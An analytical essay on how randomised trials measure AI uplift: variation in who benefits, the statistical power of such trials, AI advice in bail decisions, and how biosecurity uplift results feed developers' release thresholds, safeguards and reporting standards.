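Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions and said that publishing the details might help others go faster. He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

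### From finished tasks to faster research

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. A company can track such progress by counting how many research tasks its agents finish without help.

Estimating how much time an AI agent saves requires more than its success rate. METR (2026) notes that to estimate how much AI speeds up research from its measure of the length of task a model can complete, one also has to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, and checking and repairing the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and trying an agent first takes 15 minutes of instructions and checking. If the agent succeeds half of the time, the researcher spends on average 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 hours, a saving of 42%. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the saving is 17%. If checking is harder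 and each attempt takes an hour in all, the saving at a 50% success rate falls to 17%, and at 25% the task takes longer on average than it would without the agent.

The success rate also depends on which tasks people give the agent. If they hold back tasks they expect it to fail, the company measures a higher success rate than the agent would have across all their work. The developers in METR's study held back the tasks where AI would help most, which biased its estimate downward.

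## Finding out who gains most from AI

Most researchers who have run AI trials, including METR and Hong and colleagues, report an average effect, sometimes with a few subgroup comparisons. An employer choosing which staff get a licence, or a safety team worried about one kind of attacker, would learn more from τ(x), the average effect among people with particular characteristics. The methods for estimating τ(x) can be used outside marketing. The main obstacle is that most AI trials are small.

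A few researchers have tried anyway. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports causal forests fitted to trials of a tool that uses personalised AI counterfactuals to make distant policy risks feel close. In one comparison of 644 people, more favourable attitudes to AI went with a slightly larger effect on one outcome (a coefficient of 0.09), but the 95% interval included zero (−0.08 to 0.26). The forest also used information such as how many AI suggestions each person accepted, which can't help decide whom to treat because nobody knows it before treatment starts. If the treatment changed how many suggestions people accepted, using that number could also distort the estimates.

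### Do weaker workers gain more?

The best-known early results suggested that AI helps weaker performers most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review several of these studies in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the effects on the most experienced agents were small. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 professionals and found larger gains among weaker performers. In a trial with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the weaker performers improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

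Expressing gains as percentages exaggerates this pattern. If AI adds one point to everybody's score, a person who starts at 4 gains 25% and a person who starts at 8 gains 12.5%.

Cruces and colleagues' own experiment avoids that problem by measuring everyone on the same scale. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more, which shrank the gap between the groups from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. Scores in the AI group varied widely, so a ceiling on the marks doesn't explain the result. In a follow-up without AI, less educated participants who had used it earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. However, the experiment took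 only about 21 minutes, and the main task supplied all the information participants needed.

Other studies in the same review found the reverse. Otis and colleagues found that AI business advice had no significant average effect for Kenyan entrepreneurs, but stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. Daniotti and colleagues analysed data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers. AI can supply knowledge that a beginner lacks, but some tasks require the user to judge which advice to follow.

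In the Alibaba trial, using the AI assistant made the strongest customer service agents perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* divides the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. Using the assistant raised ratings for the weakest fifth by 2.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered them for the best fifth by 1.5. The best agents' customers also came back more often with the same problem. These figures estimate the effect of using the assistant. The effect of having access to it is smaller because the usage rate was only 39% among the weakest agents and 18% among the best. The best agents spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly, so the researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine for handling several chats at once.

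### A false pattern that looks like skill

Part of the apparent advantage for weaker people can come from how researchers measure skill. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with an average error of 10 points, and AI makes no difference to either. On the cases they read without AI, one is unlucky and averages 12 while the other is lucky and averages 8. With AI, both average 10. Because of this regression to the mean, the "weaker" radiologist seems to have improved by 2 points and the "stronger" one to have worsened by 2.

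*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this problem can be, using data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. When the same cases were used to measure both skill and the benefit of AI, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more. When skill was measured on one set of cases and the benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant. The Alibaba trial avoids the problem because it ranked agents on earlier ratings and compared treated agents with controls in the same fifth of that ranking.

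The radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who benefited either. Yu and colleagues ran 45 tests on individual diagnostic tasks and found one significant link, which disappeared after they corrected for multiple testing. The AI's accuracy on each case was a better guide, since radiologists gained more when its prediction was closer to the truth.

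How much a person gains from AI may depend more on their skill with AI than on their skill at the task. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports an experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains, but the ability to elicit, filter and check the model's answers did. Researchers would have to measure that ability in both groups before the trial to use it in an uplift model.

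### Subgroups in the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of language models. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

| Characteristic | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
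| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Earlier use of language models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

None of these estimates is significant, but they don't show that the effect is the same for everybody. Across all participants, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. If the estimate in the last row is correct, AI would raise a 55% chance of success to about 79% for someone one standard deviation below average in earlier use, and hardly change it for someone one standard deviation above. A difference that large would be very important, but the trial could not confirm it or rule it out.

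Reasoning ability illustrates the difference between predicting an outcome and predicting an effect. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds of success, but the study found no sign that it changed how much AI helped. A response model would therefore rank the best reasoners first, but these results give no reason to expect an uplift model to do the same. The evidence is limited because only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study.

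The earlier sample-size rules explain why the intervals are so wide. The estimated average effect on cell culture was 13.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.8. If a characteristic divides the participants into equal halves, the difference in effect between the halves has a standard error of about 15.5 points. The difference would have to be about 43 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, for example if AI added 35 points for one half and subtracted 8 for the other. The trial had only about a 14% chance of detecting a difference as large as the average effect itself. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 1,600 people.

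Cruces and colleagues found a gap of 0.41 standard deviations between the two groups' gains, which is about 3.5 standard errors in their data. With 150 participants, the same gap would be about 1.25 standard errors, and three out of four such trials would fail to detect it.

### Differences between developers and between tasks

METR's second trial had far more tasks than people, which makes it possible to compare groups of tasks. An independent reanalysis of the data that METR released estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, which would also make the tasks they withheld a serious source of bias. But the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives, partly because it gave a larger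 gap, and did not calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The reanalysis also estimated an effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% speedup. With 57 developers and about 800 tasks, a typical developer contributed around seven tasks in each condition. If a task's actual time usually differs from its forecast by a factor of two, the 95% interval for one developer would run from taking half as long with AI to taking twice as long. The model pulls such noisy estimates towards the average, which makes extreme values less misleading, but the data still can't reliably show who gained most.

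### What would make individual differences visible

Having each person do many tasks with and without AI would help most. If someone's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, and they do k tasks in each condition, then across participants

variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + 2σ²/k

With σ = 10 points and ten tasks per condition, noise adds 20 to the variance of the estimated effects. If that variance is 45, the true effects have a variance of about 25, or a standard deviation of about 5 points. With one task per condition, noise would add 200, eight times the variance of the true effects. Even with many tasks, researchers learn only each person's average effect over those tasks.

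A trial can also estimate how the effect varies between tasks:

effect for person i on task j = overall average + difference for person i + difference for task j + anything particular to that pair

This requires many people to attempt each task, some with AI and some without. The task term may be large, since in Hong and colleagues' chat logs the models gave good instructions for cell culture but poor ones for cloning. If it is larger than the person term, an employer would gain more by advising all staff on which tasks to use AI for than by choosing which staff get access to it.

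Measuring skill before the trial, on tasks that play no part in the outcome, avoids the false pattern that Yu and colleagues found. Pooling ten trials as large as Hong and colleagues' would provide roughly the 1,600 people calculated above, if they all measured experience in the same way and used comparable tasks. Analysts should compare the subgroups within each trial and then combine the results, because comparing a trial of experts with a trial of novices would mix the effect of expertise with every other difference between the trials, including which model people used.

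### When an average hides a capable few

Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, which is easy to miss in an average. For example, AI might greatly help the few people who can recognise good advice and slightly mislead everyone else, and the average alone would not show this.

| Group | Share of participants | Success without AI | Success with AI | Change (points) |
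|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 5% | 20% | 60% | +40 |
| Everyone else | 95% | 12% | 10% | −2 |
| All participants | 100% | 12.4% | 12.5% | +0.1 |

A trial of 150 people would include seven or eight capable people, about four in each condition, and would most likely report no effect. Even if the trial measured the average effect of 0.1 points perfectly, that would be the wrong number for a safety team to use if attackers are not a random sample of participants. If half of the people who would attempt an attack are capable, the average effect among attackers is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 2 = 19 points.

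The average could also mislead in the other direction. AI might help many beginners finish an easy step without helping the people who could complete the remaining steps.

Researchers can measure more than AI's average effect without knowing who the capable people are. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) plots the effect of AI access on the share of students who reach each test score. In a misuse trial, the same kind of plot could show more people reaching the highest scores even if the average hadn't changed. The trial would need a large sample because so few people score that high. Detecting a rise from 1% to 4% in the share of people reaching those scores would take about 420 people in each group.

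By the same formula, researchers who recruit capable people directly need only about 20 per group to detect the jump from 20% to 60%. A general sample would need around 800 participants to include that many capable people by chance, and the researchers would still have to identify them.

Anyone can claim that a null result conceals a group that AI helps, and if they search enough groups, they will probably find one that seems to benefit, even if AI affects nobody. Researchers therefore need to name the group, the measure and the expected direction before they see the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats analysis without such a plan as a threat to a study's conclusions, and stresses that testing for differences between groups requires adequate statistical power. Naming a group in advance doesn't make up for a small sample. Hong and colleagues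 planned their comparisons by reasoning, biology experience and earlier AI use, but the results were still too imprecise to support a conclusion.

A safety team can follow up an unplanned finding about a group by recruiting people from that group for a second trial. As the example shows, this trial may need only a few dozen people.

### Deciding when to show someone the AI's advice

An organisation can also use conditional effects to decide when a person should see an AI recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for this and applies its framework to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system based on age and criminal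 history.

A demand for cash bail is a mistake if the person would have behaved well after release on a signature, but once the judge demands it, nobody can observe that outcome. Random assignment gets round this. On average, the hearings with and without advice involve the same share of people who would behave well. If the advice leads the judge to release two fewer of them per 100 hearings, it must also lead to two more unnecessary demands for cash bail. For cases with characteristics x, the effect of showing the advice is therefore

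change in cost = change in harmful releases − ℓ × change in safe releases

where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary demand for cash bail relative to that of a harmful release. The rule is to show the advice where this change is negative.

Suppose that, in 100 cases of one type, the advice reduces harmful releases from 10 to 7 but also reduces safe releases from 60 to 58, which means two more unnecessary demands for cash bail. If the two mistakes are equally bad, total harm changes by −3 + 2 = −1, so the judge should see the advice. If an unnecessary demand for cash bail is twice as bad as a harmful release, the change is −3 + 4 = +1, so the court should withhold the advice. The right policy therefore depends on a value judgement as well as on the data.

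In the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings after seeing it, compared with 69.9% when the judge had not seen it. Accuracy did not improve significantly. The advice could still have helped in some cases and done harm in others, so a rule that uses x to decide when to show it might do better than always or never showing it. x describes the case and can include the recommendation itself, so a court could show only certain kinds of advice. A judge who knew the rule might then infer something from the absence of a recommendation, in which case the trial's estimates would no longer apply.

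*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned rule for deciding when to give advice with human participants and found that it helped more when they followed the advice. A rule that correctly identifies when advice would be useful can still achieve little if people ignore the advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider when a person should follow the AI's recommendation. This is harder to learn from the same trial, because a judge made the decision in every hearing. If the judge demanded cash bail and the algorithm would have released the person, the result of following the algorithm is unknown. The researchers calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data, and choose the rule that does best in the worst case. The judge keeps the decision unless the evidence for the algorithm is strong. In Dane County the evidence was mostly against the algorithm, because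 following it in every case would have produced significantly more mistakes about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime.

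## Using an uplift result to decide on release and safeguards

A court can choose which cases a judge sees advice on. An AI developer releases one model to many people and usually knows little about them, so it makes a cruder choice about whether to release the model and how much to restrict it. The largest developers have published frameworks for this decision that set how much dangerous help a model can give before stricter safeguards apply.

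### Thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both separate helping beginners with known weapons from helping experts with new ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats |
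| Experts, new weapons | Replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention |
| Compared with | The best AI models of 2023 (expert threshold) | Tools available in 2021 (novice threshold) |

"Counterfactual" assistance means the same thing as uplift. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale.

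A model that reaches OpenAI's novice threshold, "High", needs safeguards before release. At the expert threshold, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

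Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's biological thresholds include a number. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" has the same problem. If a trial found that AI raised novices' success from 1% to 3%, either company could argue that the model had crossed its threshold or that it hadn't. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is honest about the state of the science, but leaving the evaluations unspecified lets a developer see a result before deciding what counts as dangerous.

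Neither framework requires a trial with human participants for each release. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and treats laboratory studies as optional "deep dives". If the automated scores stay below levels chosen beforehand, its safety advisers can conclude without a trial that a model is not High.

Both frameworks also have thresholds for speeding up AI research. OpenAI's High level is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic's threshold includes seeing or expecting AI progress at twice its earlier rate, if automation is a plausible cause. A July 2026 revision made clear that a large causal effect is not enough. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.4 times its earlier rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it at its earlier rate. AI has multiplied progress by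 2.5, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just continue.

### How a planning trial led to stricter safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, the policy had also required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

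The planning trial made that case hard to defend, because people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as controls. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic experiment on basic biology procedures had found no evidence that Claude helped. But the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, so it switched on AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that includes automatic filters that check requests and answers and can block them.

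So the trial did not have to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. When a developer has to rule out danger, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant. For example, a company might regard a tripling of novices' success rate as unacceptable. If a large trial gives a risk ratio of 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9, and a small one gives 1.2, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.8, only the large trial has found a significant effect. Yet the large trial is more reassuring, because it rules out a tripling. The interval in the Active Site laboratory trial ended at 2.6, so that trial was evidence against a tripling in the conditions it studied, but not against a doubling.

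OpenAI also applied its High safeguards as a precaution when it launched ChatGPT agent, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company's executives expected successors to the o3 model to reach the High level.

Precautions like these also block legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

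Those wider restrictions target skilled users, and trials with novices reveal little about such users. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic considered Opus 4 too weak to help a skilled user much with dangerous biology and gave it lighter rules, but that it no longer thinks this of its newer models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases from the company's September 2026 misuse report, all involving working scientists. Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm.

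### From a ratio to a risk

A risk ratio covers only part of what a safety team needs to know. Over a year,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage from a success

An uplift trial measures part of the middle term. Suppose there are five attempts a year, 10% of attackers can produce a workable plan, and 1% of those with a plan can carry it out. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the expected harm is 50 deaths a year. In the table, AI triples the share of attackers with a workable plan. All figures here and in the table are invented.

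| What else happens | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, for comparison | 5 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Nothing else changes | 5 | 0.3% | 150 |
| The people who needed AI to plan are half as good at the practical work | 5 | 0.2% | 100 |
| AI also doubles success at the practical work | 5 | 0.6% | 300 |
| Twice as many people try | 10 | 0.3% | 300 |
| Safeguards stop nine attackers in ten from getting any help | 5 | 0.12% | 60 |

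The same threefold gain in planning can multiply expected harm by anywhere from 1.2 to 6. Expected harm rises by the same factor as planning only if the later steps, the number of attempts and the damage all stay the same.

The number of attempts is especially hard to predict. People who try only because AI makes an attack look feasible may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway, so doubling the attempts might not double the harm. Some may switch from another kind of attack, in which case part of the harm would have happened without AI. A company that monitors its model might also catch people who would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

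Trials that remove the safeguards estimate the second row, but the model the public gets is closer to the last row. The difference between the two rows, 90 expected deaths a year, is the benefit of the safeguards, which the company can weigh against the research they obstruct. Deciding whether a letter earns more than it costs involves the same comparison. If the true number of attempts is one every 20 years instead of five a year, every figure in the last column is a hundred times smaller, and so is the benefit of the safeguards, even though the risk ratio is the same.

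No uplift trial can supply that number. Anthropic's five cases can't supply it either, because they include only people the company detected, and nobody has established what those people intended.

The forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial seem to have allowed somewhat for all this, since when they were asked to imagine a fivefold gain, they raised their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak by much less than fivefold.

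### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 10% of novices could do a task with the tools available in 2021, 30% can do it with current public models, and 33% can do it with a new model. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by a tenth compared with the public models.

The argument for comparing a new model with existing tools is that this isolates what the release changes. If anyone can download a model that gives novices a 30% success rate, withholding the new one keeps that rate only three percentage points lower and denies everyone else its benefits. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase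 overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which is the "boiling frog" problem that one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described. When several companies release models, no single one is responsible for the total. If two rivals take turns releasing models, and each model makes novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, each company can truthfully report after each of its releases that it added little. After ten releases, novices are about six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

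Anthropic moved towards the marginal view when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its previous policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. But the new policy also commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

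A developer needs both comparisons. Comparing a model with existing tools shows what withholding it would achieve, while comparing it with a fixed year shows how much danger has built up, whoever caused it. The fixed-year comparison is harder to make because nobody can now fully recreate the conditions of 2021, though Active Site's filtered internet is a reasonable approximation.

Researchers could instead compare each model with the next and multiply the resulting ratios, but the errors accumulate. If each of ten independent ratios is uncertain by 20% either way, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8.

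### The case for regular trials

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, argues in an essay for METR that laboratory trials should become routine, perhaps two a year at first. Developers could once cite models' poor scores on biology benchmarks as evidence of safety. By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but a high score does not establish that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Under Righetti's proposal, companies would still run benchmarks on each new model and use the trials to judge how far to trust the benchmark results.

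The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two question-set benchmarks. Benchmarks can be rerun on each new model, but he notes that models beat most of them within months, so the yearly costs are closer together. Companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. He considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since this first trial took four people more than a year.

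He also says that once participants are in place, letting them use another model is straightforward. That is true if everyone shares a pool of models, as they did in 2025. To learn which model helps more, researchers would need a separate group for each, and detecting anything but a large difference could take hundreds more people.

Registering forecasts before the results are known makes a trial more informative. Without forecasts, people on either side could have said afterwards that they had expected the Active Site result. The registered forecasts showed that most forecasters had expected a larger effect, and Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

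The most obvious objection is that the results come too late. Companies often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four frontier models came out during this trial. Its laboratory sessions ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If trials ran every six months with the same delay, the newest published evidence would sometimes be about a year old.

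Righetti accepts this where a company can reverse its decision. If a trial reveals a problem with a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies. Even with a hosted model, the company can't take back advice that someone has already received.

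Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti thinks recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months. A company that started only after a trial showed a danger would leave its model unprotected in the meantime. He therefore separates the date when a company should begin building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. Starting early also gives the company time to reduce false alarms, which can be numerous, judging by Fable 5.

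A trial may also understate what practised users could do. Participants have only a few weeks to learn how to use the models, and other companies may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. OpenAI treats the result of any one-off attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound. It can repeat an automated test when someone finds a better prompt, but it would need a new trial to find out whether better-trained people would do better. But a trial can overstate the real danger, since Active Site's participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the danger overall.

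His proposal also fits the novice thresholds better than the expert ones, because teams of experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

### What a report must disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision only if they know how the developer got its evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including Righetti, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. The main standard covers benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Most of the main standard's questions also apply to uplift studies, and the right-hand column adapts them to a trial.

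| Part of the standard | What a report on a trial should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Whom the participants stand in for, and which results would rule dangerous help in or out |
| Tasks and grading | The number and type of tasks, an example, how graders worked and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and participants' training and tools |
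| Performance | Results for each group, with their uncertainty |
| Baseline | Who the controls were, how they were recruited and what they could use |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

Small omissions from a report can matter a great deal. Anthropic doesn't explain the ± figures in its planning trial, so it's unclear whether the gain with Opus 4 could be due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues cite the same trial as the kind of study that could provide much valuable information, but less if outsiders can't examine its methods. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers often can't tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

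Because the thresholds are vague, the most useful item in the reporting standard may be the result that would have changed the conclusion. If a company states that result before the trial, it can't quietly reinterpret an unwelcome number afterwards. However, the standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a trial with ten people and a poor marking scheme could satisfy every item, though readers could at least see how weak it was.

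Some details are dangerous to publish, such as the exact tasks or the mistakes that made a plan fail. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out the number of participants, the time limit or the confidence interval, because these wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

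Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic may redact material to protect intellectual property, as well as for public safety, privacy and legal reasons, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Outside experts who review a risk report see nearly everything, and they publish a judgement on whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any are relevant to the experts' disagreements with the company. But the policy automatically requires this review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research. Heavy redaction of the biological evidence for a model below that threshold would not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time.

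Independent researchers can try to negotiate a contractual right to publish. Paskov and colleagues found that this depends on bargaining power, and a team that needs a developer's permission to test that developer's model may not have much.
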